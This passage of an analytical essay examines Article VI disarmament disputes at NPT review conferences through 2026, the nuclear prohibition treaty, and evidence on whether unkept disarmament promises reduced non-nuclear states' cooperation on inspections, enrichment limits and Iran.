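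By 2005 the members could not even agree to discuss the steps. The American delegation opposed an agenda that referred to the outcome of 2000, and Egypt opposed one that left it out. The Brazilian diplomat Sérgio Duarte, who presided, had to spend more than two of the conference's four weeks on the agenda and other procedure. Iran also resisted criticism of its uranium enrichment programme, which it had hidden from the IAEA for many years. The conference ended without substantive agreement. Disputes over Iran and the Middle East contributed to the failure, but the American repudiation of earlier disarmament commitments was a direct cause. No one can show that such a repudiation directly caused the failures since.

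Non-nuclear states learned from the 2000 and 2005 review conferences that they could win specific promises, but that those promises did not survive a change of government in Washington. Their only way to punish the reversal was to complain about it at the next conference.

### The action plan of 2010

The 2010 conference met in better circumstances. In Prague the year before, President Barack Obama had called for a world without nuclear weapons, and he and the Russian president had signed New START a few weeks before the conference opened. Non-nuclear states again asked for deadlines. Under an early draft, the five nuclear-weapon states would have begun consultations on disarmament by 2011, and a conference in 2014 would have discussed a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons, but the five had both dates removed.

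The five nuclear-weapon states accepted a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament. Most of these repeated older commitments without dates, but the five agreed to report in 2014 on some of them. The United States, Britain and Russia also promised to help convene a 2012 conference on the proposed Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Egypt, which then led the Non-Aligned Movement, had made this its main demand, and the United States accepted it over Israel's objections.

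The five nuclear-weapon states delivered their reports in 2014, mostly describing policies they already had. The Middle East conference did not take place. In November 2012 the United States announced that it could not be held, citing conditions in the region and disagreement over its terms, and Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting the following spring in protest. No review conference since 2010 has agreed on a final document.

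### Three conferences without agreement

In 2015 Egypt and other Arab states tried to revive the Middle East conference. Under the final draft, the UN secretary-general would have convened it by 1 March 2016, even if Israel and its neighbours had not settled the agenda. The United States, supported by Britain and Canada, blocked consensus, and *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) names this proposal as the reason. The three governments were in effect protecting the interests of Israel, which had never joined the treaty. Arab governments then took the idea to the UN General Assembly, where they needed only a majority. Since 2019 the Assembly has held conferences on the zone, but Israel and the United States have not attended.

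Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022. It objected to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which its troops had seized that March. Many non-nuclear states had criticised the disarmament section as weak, but they were prepared to accept it.

The dispute in 2026 was over Iran, which the United States and Israel had bombed in June 2025 and again from February 2026. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused to be singled out, and it objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The Arms Control Association gave the same explanation in *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

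The United States and Iran blamed each other. The American representative said that the United States had been ready to join the consensus and that Iran had held the members "hostage", according to the United Nations. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, told reporters that no single state had blocked agreement, because he had seen that members did not agree and had not put the draft forward. He called the wording on Iran "a very important reason" but mentioned difficulties with other sections. Chatham House regards Iran as the primary cause, but thinks the conference might still have failed over North Korea or Zaporizhzhia if the dispute over Iran had been resolved.

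Slow progress on Article VI did not cause these three failures, although delegates argued about it at all of them. Two did involve a different double-standard complaint, that powerful states exempt themselves and their friends from the rules. In 2015 Arab governments complained about Israel's exemption. In 2026 Iran's representatives pointed out that two nuclear-armed states had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. But Iran would have had its own reasons to keep a finding against it out of the document even if the five nuclear-weapon states had been disarming quickly.

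### How the disarmament language weakened in 2026

The complaint about Article VI affected the contents of the 2026 draft more than its fate. Viet circulated a first version early to leave time for negotiation, and the draft shrank from 13 pages to 8 over five versions. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels with each other, worked together to remove specific commitments. The United Nations' account and Rauf's comparison of the last two versions show how the text changed.

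| Subject | In earlier drafts | In the final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | An urgent task | No mention of urgency |
| Permanent treaty | Does not imply permanent possession of nuclear weapons | Removed |
| Promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010 | Members "reaffirm" them | Members "recall" them |
| A successor to New START | Mentioned | Removed |
| Modernisation and growth of arsenals | Criticised | Removed |
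| No first use of nuclear weapons | Mentioned | Removed |
| American nuclear weapons in allied countries | A neutral reference to "ongoing discussion" | Removed |
| Discussion of the five's reports | In open meetings | In private meetings |

The second row concerns the 1995 bargain that made the treaty permanent. Non-nuclear states had long insisted that it did not also make the five nuclear states' arsenals permanent. In 2026 the five only had to keep the sentence saying so out of the text to resist this claim without openly denying it.

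The members would have called for "constructive dialogue" to ease tension, rather than for negotiations, and would have noted that this "could facilitate future arms control discussions". That falls short of the duty to negotiate in Article VI. Mexico's delegation objected that talking about dialogue was no substitute for disarmament and could "idealise a supposed stability" based on nuclear weapons. The five might answer that rivals who are not talking have to begin with dialogue, and that they could hardly promise negotiations that China was refusing to enter.

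Non-nuclear states won some points. Most members supported the test-ban treaty, and the American delegation failed to remove a passage on the need for nuclear-weapon states to ratify it and keep refraining from tests. Rauf regrets that a separate phrase recognising a norm against testing disappeared, partly because of Russia. The draft also acknowledged calls to help people harmed by nuclear tests and to clean up test sites. IPS's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (2026) calls this a first for a review conference and credits campaigners and affected communities.

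One section of the draft would have strengthened later reviews by having members hold structured discussions of the national reports of the five nuclear-weapon states at the next conference. Many non-nuclear states wanted these discussions as a way of holding the five to account. When the rest of the draft collapsed, the United States proposed adopting this section by itself. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected to separating it from the rest, and Chatham House reports that Iran also opposed this. Earlier that week the Netherlands, speaking for a group of mostly European states, had proposed cutting the preparatory meetings from three to two to improve efficiency. Rauf saw this as an attempt to relieve pressure on NATO and to undo part of the 1995 package, and other members rejected the proposal.

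After the conference, the New Agenda Coalition said that many non-nuclear states had shown "considerable flexibility" and complained that it had expected more from the five nuclear-weapon states. Rauf reports that the American delegation closed by reminding the other members that the treaty was named for non-proliferation and was "not the nuclear disarmament treaty". Canada, a NATO ally of the United States, asked the five to "honour their word".

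### The humanitarian initiative

After 2010, more non-nuclear states concluded that bargaining with the five would gain them little more, and some began looking for a method that did not need the five's consent. They started from a sentence in the 2010 final document, in which all members, including the five, expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had pressed for this wording.

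Governments usually discussed nuclear weapons in terms of security and deterrence, on which the nuclear powers could claim special expertise. But every government had standing to speak about what a nuclear explosion does to people, because fallout and disrupted food supplies would cross borders. Norway held a conference on these effects in Oslo in March 2013, and more than 120 governments attended. The participants heard that no state or relief organisation could cope adequately with the immediate aftermath of a nuclear explosion in a populated area. The five nuclear-weapon states jointly stayed away, arguing that the meeting would distract from practical steps towards disarmament.

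Mexico held a second conference in February 2014, where the Marshall Islands made the accusation it later relied on in court. The third, in Vienna that December, drew 158 governments, including the United States and Britain. Austria issued a pledge there to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons for everyone, but no global treaty did the same for nuclear weapons. More than 100 governments had endorsed the pledge by the end of the 2015 review conference.

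This argument avoided some weaknesses of the complaint about Article VI. A nuclear-weapon state could say that it had cut its arsenal and was willing to negotiate, but this did not answer the claim that any use of the remaining weapons would be a catastrophe. That claim also did not depend on how strictly one read the treaty. The nuclear powers mainly replied that deterrence prevents such a catastrophe by preventing war, and the conferences could not settle whether that was true.

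### The prohibition treaty

In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The United States had urged its NATO allies to vote against, warning that a ban could interfere with the alliance's nuclear plans. The choice of the General Assembly was important because its rules allow decisions by vote. The five nuclear-weapon states stayed away from the negotiations but could not stop them.

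The conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a research project that tracks support for the ban. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, and did so because its parliament had insisted. The treaty came into force on 22 January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it.

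Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their territory. These bans apply equally to every member, with no equivalent of the 1967 cut-off date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A nuclear-armed state could join if it agreed to destroy its weapons on a fixed schedule under verification, and in 2022 the members set the limit at ten years. A country that hosts another's weapons would also have to remove them by a deadline. Under the text reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, both kinds of state must report on their progress at every meeting until they have finished. Article VI of the NPT contains no such schedule or reporting duty.

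On paper, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons corrects almost everything that non-nuclear states had complained of since 1968. But no nuclear-armed state has joined, and the treaty binds only its members. Nearly all of them had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so their main new duties are the bans on hosting weapons, threatening to use them and helping others with forbidden activities. Supporters expect the ban to work gradually, by making nuclear weapons less respectable. Susi Snyder of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty, told IPS that one way to change the nuclear powers' minds was "increasing the stigmatisation" of the weapons.

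Opponents argue that the ban divides governments that need to cooperate and could weaken the 1968 treaty, according to *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. For example, a country might focus on the ban and lose interest in the older treaty's reviews and inspections. So far the ban's supporters have stayed in both treaties. They took an active part in the 2026 review conference and kept a mention of the ban in its final draft. Rauf reports that France resisted even a neutral statement that the ban exists.

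Kyrgyzstan's signature in September 2025 brought the number of countries that had signed or joined the ban to 99, a majority of the world's states, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). By the end of November 2026, the ban had 75 full members and 26 more signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Support is weakest among countries that rely on American protection. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) lists Japan and South Korea as opposed, and Australia and the Marshall Islands as undecided. The Marshall Islands had taken all nine nuclear-armed states to court, but it depends on the United States for its defence.

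Members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presiding. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026). The declaration attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other states to join the treaty (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). Members also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

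These governments could agree more easily than the members of the 1968 treaty because the states with the most to lose did not take part. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

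## Did the complaint cost the nuclear powers anything?

The five nuclear-weapon states have faced complaints about disarmament for more than fifty years, and the evidence suggests that these complaints have harmed their interests, but not by much. There is no good evidence that any government built nuclear weapons or left the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the five were slow to disarm. However, some non-nuclear states have refused stricter inspections or opposed new limits on making nuclear fuel, often citing unequal treatment or the unkept promise to disarm. Most of them also had commercial, military or regional reasons, so it is hard to say how much the promise itself mattered.

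### Why an unkept promise might matter

In 2009 a bipartisan commission on American nuclear strategy warned that some countries "may not show the nuclear restraint the United States desires" unless the nuclear powers took further steps to rely less on their weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that supports arms reductions, quotes the warning to show that this concern is not radical. Sceptics answer that the United States has already made enormous cuts and got little in return. In *A Nonproliferation and Disarmament Colloquy*, a debate with Wellen, Ford, the former State Department official who defended the narrow reading of Article VI, asked where the "payoff" in cooperation had been.

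*Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf 2012) tries to separate the several arguments each side relies on. A nuclear power's weapons or policies could directly prompt another state to seek its own weapons. The link could also be indirect, if non-nuclear states resent the lack of disarmament and stop helping to enforce the rules, so that a country seeking the bomb meets fewer obstacles. Some critics deny both links. Others expect disarmament to encourage proliferation, because allies that rely on American nuclear protection might want their own weapons if the United States disarmed.

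Knopf also wrote a shorter version for officials, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*. It lists five factors that could create or prevent a link between disarmament and nonproliferation: security, the treaty's institutions, norms about nuclear weapons, domestic politics and psychology.

Critics usually argue first that governments seek nuclear weapons for security against regional rivals, so what the United States does with its arsenal makes no difference to them. Knopf replies that the rival is sometimes one of the five, as China is for India. He concludes that disarmament may be irrelevant to some states but highly relevant to others. But the Indian example has little to do with unfairness, because Chinese disarmament would make India safer whether or not China had ever promised it.

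Non-nuclear states have some bargaining power because the treaty's review conferences work by consensus and the IAEA needs governments' consent for any new inspection powers. A government can withhold its consent until it wins a concession on disarmament. But most non-nuclear states want strong inspections for their own safety, so blocking them would hurt those states themselves, and the nuclear powers know this.

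Norms could matter if the five nuclear powers made nuclear weapons seem legitimate by keeping them. Ford mentions this argument but clearly doubts it. Domestic politics may matter more. A president who wants to accept tougher inspections has to persuade a parliament and perhaps a navy or a nuclear industry, and opponents can easily explain their objection that the nuclear powers haven't kept their promise to disarm.

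Knopf finds the psychological argument most convincing. People who think they have been treated unfairly often react strongly, especially when the other party has broken an agreement. Officials might therefore refuse to help strengthen or enforce the treaty even though they oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. This comes closest to a legitimacy cost in the strict sense, because the sense of unfairness itself changes what the government does.

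He concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament would, on balance, increase support for non-proliferation, though probably only modestly. This is partly because neither side's arguments hold everywhere, so he thinks some link probably exists in some places. That seems right, but the link may be too weak to change many decisions. He has more direct evidence on the danger of alarming allies. In an earlier project, he found that allies judge American protection mainly by the quality of the relationship, the extent of defence cooperation and how often Washington consults them, and less by the number of warheads.

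In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, Finnemore (2008) asks more broadly why a state much stronger than all others often fails to get its way. Part of her answer is that it needs others to accept its power as legitimate, which only they can decide to do. Unrestrained hypocrisy makes them less willing. But she thinks some hypocrisy is useful to a dominant state, because it lets the state profess ideals it cannot always live up to, and those ideals can still have lasting effects.

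Article VI fits this description rather well. The promise to negotiate helped the nuclear powers get a treaty that served them, and they have only partly kept that promise. It was a net loss for them only if the later resentment harmed them more than making the promise helped them, and few of their critics claim that it did.

### Why states sought nuclear weapons

If slow disarmament led directly to proliferation, some countries should have sought the bomb because of it. In the 1960s, forecasters thought that 20 to 25 states might soon have nuclear weapons. Nine have them now. Scheinman (2021), a former American envoy on non-proliferation, points out that the total was the same thirty years before he wrote, because South Africa gave up its weapons and North Korea acquired some. His explanations include a widely shared norm against proliferation, cooperation between the major powers, and American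 promises to defend allies.

The countries that did start weapons programmes generally feared a particular enemy or doubted that a particular ally would protect them. Pakistan began its programme in earnest after India defeated it in 1971. South Korea and Taiwan explored nuclear weapons in the 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops from Asia and improving its relations with China. Both stopped under American pressure. Many South Koreans now favour a national arsenal, but they worry that the United States might not fight North Korea on their behalf, which is almost the opposite of complaining that it has not disarmed.

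Brazil and Argentina are a better test, because their diplomats had condemned the treaty as discriminatory since the 1960s and both countries had secret nuclear programmes. They ended their rivalry in the 1980s, when civilian governments replaced military ones, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The treaty was still just as unequal as it had been in 1968, so the complaint, though sincere, had not been the main obstacle to their joining.

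North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the crisis began in October 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium for bombs in breach of an earlier agreement. The country expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal in January 2003, blaming American hostility and calling the IAEA a tool of American policy. These complaints were about how the rules were enforced against North Korea, and faster disarmament by the five would have done little to address them.

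The direct link therefore looks weak, and many supporters of disarmament would agree. Ford observes that few people seriously think Iran or North Korea would lose interest in nuclear weapons if the United States had fewer. The indirect link concerns the much larger group of governments that do not want nuclear weapons but can strengthen or weaken the rules.

### The Additional Protocol

After inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA drew up a stricter agreement called the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must report activities that ordinary safeguards do not cover, such as mining uranium and making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but Brazil, Egypt and a few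 others with significant nuclear activities have not.

The nuclear powers and their allies have often tried to make the protocol standard for all states. At the 2010 review conference, members encouraged every state to adopt it but recorded that each had a sovereign right to decide. Knopf gives the protocol as an example of what non-nuclear states resent, since it adds to their obligations while the five nuclear powers have yet to meet their own obligation to disarm.

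Brazil made this argument in its 2008 National Defence Strategy, saying it would accept no further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament. Its Congress had made a similar point in 1998, when it approved accession to the treaty on the understanding that the five nuclear powers would take effective measures to end the arms race and eliminate nuclear weapons.

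But Brazil had other reasons to keep inspectors at a distance. It enriches uranium at a plant in Resende, using centrifuges that its navy developed. In 2004 it screened the machines from inspectors, saying it had to protect commercial secrets, and the IAEA accepted a partial view after months of argument. The navy also wants a nuclear-powered submarine, and officers dislike the idea of foreign inspectors asking about the workshops that supply it. Brazilian officials add that their country is already unusually open, because both Argentine and IAEA inspectors visit its plants.

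The disarmament record improved in 2010, when the United States and Russia signed New START and the five accepted a new action plan, but Brazil's position did not change. This counts against the idea that slow disarmament was the main obstacle, though not conclusively, since a Brazilian official could reasonably say that one treaty limiting two arsenals was not much progress.

The seven countries that campaigned together in the New Agenda Coalition all pressed the complaint strongly and in public. Five of them have brought the Additional Protocol into force. Brazil, which has centrifuges and a submarine programme to protect, and Egypt, which borders Israel, refused. A government's view of Article VI is evidently a poor guide to whether it will accept tougher inspections.

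Egypt says it will not take on new obligations while Israel remains outside the treaty. Its charge of a double standard is about the exemption of a friend of the United States rather than about Article VI. Egypt has long used the treaty this way. According to *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026), President Gamal Abdel Nasser, unable to get nuclear weapons of his own, renounced them and used the treaty to stigmatise Israel.

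Egypt's policy on chemical weapons makes its motive for refusing the Additional Protocol clearer. Egypt has never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it also cites Israel's nuclear weapons as the reason for that. The convention sets the same rules for every member, and the United States and Russia have both declared their stocks destroyed under it. If Egypt were mainly objecting to unequal treaties or broken promises, it would have much less reason to stay out. It seems more likely that Egypt wants something to trade for Israeli disarmament, and that it would still refuse the protocol if the five recognized nuclear powers gave up their weapons and Israel did not.

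The complaint may still have made a difference in these cases. Eisentraut (2024) notes in *Standard Deviation* that not everyone who accuses Western governments of hypocrisy wants them to behave more consistently. Brazil may be comfortable with a disarmament condition that the five are unlikely to meet. But because the five have not finished disarming, Brazil has an excuse that most of the world regards as fair. If it could cite only its centrifuges and its submarine, other countries would find it easier to press for inspections.

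Brazil also got a concession. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules on selling enrichment technology and made the Additional Protocol a condition of sale, but it accepted a regional inspection arrangement as a temporary substitute, and only the one between Brazil and Argentina qualified. Both countries belong to the group, which decides by consensus, so either could have blocked the rule. They got the exception because of this veto, and it is unclear whether the argument about fairness also helped.

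### Limits on making nuclear fuel

Most power reactors need enriched uranium, in which the share of the isotope uranium-235 has been raised from less than 1 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent. The machines that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it to about 90 per cent, which is suitable for bombs. A country with an enrichment plant can therefore obey the treaty and still be close to a weapon. Plants that separate plutonium from used fuel raise a similar problem.

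In February 2004 President Bush proposed that suppliers should refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have a working plant. He offered reliable access to fuel in exchange. Under this rule Japan, Germany and the Netherlands could have continued to enrich uranium, while countries without plants would have depended on them. The rule would have created a new inequality among the non-nuclear states, in addition to the existing one between them and the five nuclear powers.

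Developing countries objected that the ban would violate their rights under Article IV. Canada, which has large uranium deposits, also objected because it did not want to rule out selling enriched uranium instead of ore. Australia and South Africa had similar interests. In 2011 the suppliers abandoned the ban for countries without plants and agreed on conditions that a buyer must meet.

The American proposal failed in its original form, and it took seven years to agree on something weaker. Part of the reason was that the nuclear powers had lost legitimacy, since even governments with no plans to enrich uranium and little commercial reason to object opposed the ban. But those governments were mainly defending their equal right to technology. The five nuclear powers' record on disarmament made the request look worse, though Canada's opposition suggests that the ban would have met strong resistance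 anyway.

Suspicion of the new limits also affected a proposal that was meant to help. The IAEA planned a bank of low-enriched uranium, from which a country could buy fuel if its supplier cut it off for political reasons. Several developing countries feared that the bank was a first step towards taking away their right to enrich. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. The rules did not require buyers to promise to forgo enrichment, although some of the bank's sponsors had originally hoped for that promise.

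In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised to give up enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear cooperation. It also insisted that if the United States later offered better conditions to another non-nuclear state in the Middle East, the Emirates could ask for the same. The Emirati government wanted to be sure that it would not end up worse off than its neighbours, and it did not hold out for disarmament by the five recognised nuclear powers. To satisfy the Emirates, the United States had to limit its freedom in later negotiations.

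### Votes on Iran

The Non-Aligned Movement, which includes most developing countries, has repeatedly defended Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy and criticised the selective enforcement of the rules. These statements by themselves did little harm to the United States. The votes that the movement's members cast when they sat on the IAEA's 35-member board or the UN Security Council mattered more.

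| Date | Decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | IAEA board finds that Iran has not complied with safeguards | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | IAEA board reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| December 2006 | Security Council imposes its first sanctions | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2007 | Security Council adds sanctions | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2008 | Security Council adds sanctions | 14 | 0 | 1 |
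| June 2010 | Security Council adds much tougher sanctions | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| June 2022 | IAEA board urges Iran to explain traces of uranium | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| June 2025 | IAEA board again finds that Iran has not complied | 19 | 3 | 11 |

If resentment over disarmament had made governments less willing to enforce the treaty, opposition should have been greatest when the disarmament record was worst. The Security Council's votes on Iran did not follow that pattern. The first two rounds of sanctions passed unanimously under President Bush, soon after his government had disowned some of the thirteen disarmament steps. The most divided vote came in June 2010, less than two weeks after a successful review conference and two months after the signing of New START. There are too few votes to prove much, and the 2010 sanctions were harsher than the earlier ones, but the votes do not support the idea that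 disarmament makes other governments more willing to enforce the treaty.

The governments that declined to back measures against Iran had more specific reasons. Brazil and Turkey voted against the 2010 sanctions because they had just persuaded Iran to send some of its enriched uranium abroad under a deal they thought the sanctions would wreck. Brazil had abstained in September 2005 and then voted to report Iran in February 2006. Between those votes, Iran had resumed work on enrichment and Russia and China had agreed to support the report, while the five nuclear powers had kept their weapons. India, which was negotiating its own nuclear deal with Washington, voted against Iran both times.

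In return for voting to report Iran, Egypt insisted that the resolution mention the aim of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which everyone understood as a reference to Israel. American diplomats resisted and then gave way. This is a small but clear case in which the United States had to concede something to get cooperation because of a double standard, again one concerning Israel.

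Support for pressing Iran then fell sharply between 2022 and 2025, although the board's membership changes from year to year and the two resolutions were different. Rivalry between the major powers explains at least part of the fall. In a paper for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, Petrovics (2026) describes Russia and China as spoilers of sanctions they once supported. Both are nuclear-weapon states, so they can hardly have been protesting about the nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm. Some non-aligned governments also blamed the United States for leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran while Iran was still complying with it, which is a complaint about a different broken promise from the one in Article VI.

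### What statistics can and cannot settle

Motives in individual cases are open to dispute, so several researchers have looked for patterns across many countries and years. Kroenig's *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (2016) is the most direct test. It used data from 1945 to 2011 to check whether the size of the American arsenal was related to three kinds of behaviour by other states: exploring, seeking or acquiring nuclear weapons; giving sensitive nuclear help to non-nuclear states; and voting on non-proliferation in the Security Council. Kroenig found no evidence of a relationship with any of them. He concludes that security, economic and political factors explain these decisions, and that American nuclear policy has little influence on them.

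The finding is evidence against the claim that each cut in the American arsenal increases cooperation. It is weaker evidence against other versions of the argument, partly because the data are limited. The period yields only 67 annual totals for the American stockpile, and each is close to the one before. The stockpile rose until 1967 and has mostly fallen since. Adding more countries to the data does not help much, because all of them face the same American arsenal in any given year.

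By a standard approximation, two series of *n* years contain about as much evidence about their relationship as *n*(1 − *ab*)/(1 + *ab*) independent years, where *a* is the correlation of the first series with its own value a year earlier and *b* is the same for the second. If *a* is 0.95 for the stockpile and *b* is 0.8 for some measure of cooperation, the 67 years amount to about nine independent years. These values are only illustrative, but with so little independent information a researcher could easily miss a modest effect, which is all that Knopf expects.

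Researchers also differ on what to measure. Knopf argues that non-nuclear states pay less attention to the number of warheads than to signs that the five intend to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The political scientist Scott Sagan proposes judging good faith under Article VI by the specific commitments the five made at earlier review conferences. By either standard, a government that dismantled thousands of old warheads could still look insincere, for example if it refused to ratify the test-ban treaty, but Kroenig's measure would record only the dismantling.

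Kroenig covered the direct link thoroughly, but Security Council votes are a narrow measure of the indirect one. Only fifteen states vote at a time, and five of them are the nuclear-weapon states. Non-nuclear states have mostly shown their resentment by refusing the Additional Protocol or resisting limits on enrichment, and he tested neither.

Researchers have also studied whether the treaty itself restrains its members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies, of which six found that membership was associated with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In all of them, the treaty's effect is hard to isolate because governments choose whether to join. A country that never wanted nuclear weapons loses nothing by signing, so members might behave better than non-members even if the treaty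 had no effect.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this in a 2016 study. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared cases that were similar on this and other measures but differed in whether the country had joined. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, about a sixth as high.

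The matching relies on information about each country, and governments that want nuclear weapons try to hide it. A hidden difference between members and non-members could therefore explain some of the gap. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that this difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can fully settle the question, since nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random.

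If Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, a treaty that many members considered unfair still restrained them a great deal. But they compared members and non-members of the same unequal treaty, so their result does not show whether a fairer treaty, or one whose promises the five had kept, would have restrained members more.

### Experiments and surveys

Experiments avoid self-selection because researchers choose at random who hears a double-standard charge. The political scientists Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin did this in two online surveys on "whataboutism", in which a government answers criticism by pointing to similar behaviour by the critic. They published the surveys in *International Organization* in 2024.

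The first survey, in August and September 2021, gave 2,452 American adults two invented stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign country had secretly funded a candidate in a French election. In the other, a country was abusing refugees. In both, the United States criticised the country and threatened to punish it. Chow and Levin randomly varied whether the country was Russia, Turkey or Germany, and whether it refused to comment, denied the accusation, or pointed to something the United States had done, which fact-checkers in the story confirmed.

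When the reply referred to similar American conduct, approval of the American position fell by 18 percentage points compared with no comment, and support for sanctions fell by 10. When that conduct was decades old, they fell by 13 and 9 points. A reply about an unrelated issue, the torture of terrorism suspects, reduced approval by 7 points and had no clear effect on support for sanctions. Whether the reply came from Germany or Russia made little difference. People seem to have changed their minds mainly because they no longer believed the criticism was sincere.

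A second survey of 3,200 Americans in January 2022 tested whether the United States could repair the damage by replying to the charge. In the election story, no reply helped. In the refugee story, approval partly recovered if an American spokesman admitted fault and described improvements, or pointed to the country's wider record of helping refugees, but not if the spokesman dismissed the charge as a distraction.

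These results suggest that a double-standard charge can do harm that is easy to overlook, because it made the accuser's own citizens less cooperative. A president who wants to punish a country for seeking nuclear weapons needs support at home, and a convincing charge may reduce it. But Chow and Levin surveyed only Americans, did not ask about nuclear weapons, and measured opinions immediately after people had read a short story. How much legitimacy the nuclear powers lose over Article VI depends on governments elsewhere, whose officials have known about the complaint for their whole careers.

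Researchers have mostly asked people in non-nuclear states about nuclear weapons rather than about the fairness of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In one survey in Japan, about 75 per cent of people wanted their government to join the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and an experiment within the survey found that neither policy arguments nor social pressure could turn the public against it. Despite this support, the Japanese government, which relies on American protection, has not joined.

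*Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* reports the largest recent survey, which covered 27,250 people in 24 countries on six continents. The survey found broad support for both nuclear deterrence and disarmament, often from the same people. That makes it less likely that ordinary people in non-nuclear states are angry that the five have not disarmed, though the researchers did not test whether a broken promise would make anyone less willing to accept inspections.

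In a more useful experiment, researchers would tell some people in Brazil or Indonesia, chosen at random, about the five nuclear powers' record on disarmament, then ask both those people and a control group whether their country should accept the Additional Protocol. A survey of the diplomats who negotiate at review conferences would be better still. Neither seems to exist, so the best evidence about fairness and cooperation comes from people who do not make the decisions.

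### Leaving the treaty and refusing to strengthen it

Defenders of the treaty often point out that almost every country belongs to it and almost none has left. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan are the only UN members that never joined. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. If unfairness had seriously damaged the bargain, one might expect more members to have left.

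However, leaving has serious consequences even for a government that thinks the treaty unfair. It would alarm its neighbours, lose access to nuclear fuel and equipment, and invite sanctions or even an attack. The CSIS review of the statistical evidence describes governments that inherit membership from their predecessors and regret it, but stay because withdrawal would reveal their intentions. Their membership doesn't show that they accept the rules as legitimate. Most other members stay for their own security.

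A government loses much less by refusing to strengthen the treaty. If it declines the Additional Protocol, it breaks no rule and keeps all its rights as a member. It may not have to give a reason, and if it does, it can always cite the five's record on disarmament. So if unfairness has reduced cooperation, the effect should appear mainly in things members are free to refuse, which is where most of the evidence is.

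The 1995 decision to make the treaty permanent fits this pattern. According to *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of American policy on the extension, the states that wanted to make the extension conditional on disarmament were "decisively defeated". They could not credibly threaten to let the treaty lapse because they needed it too. None of them has left the treaty over the promises that the nuclear powers have since ignored.

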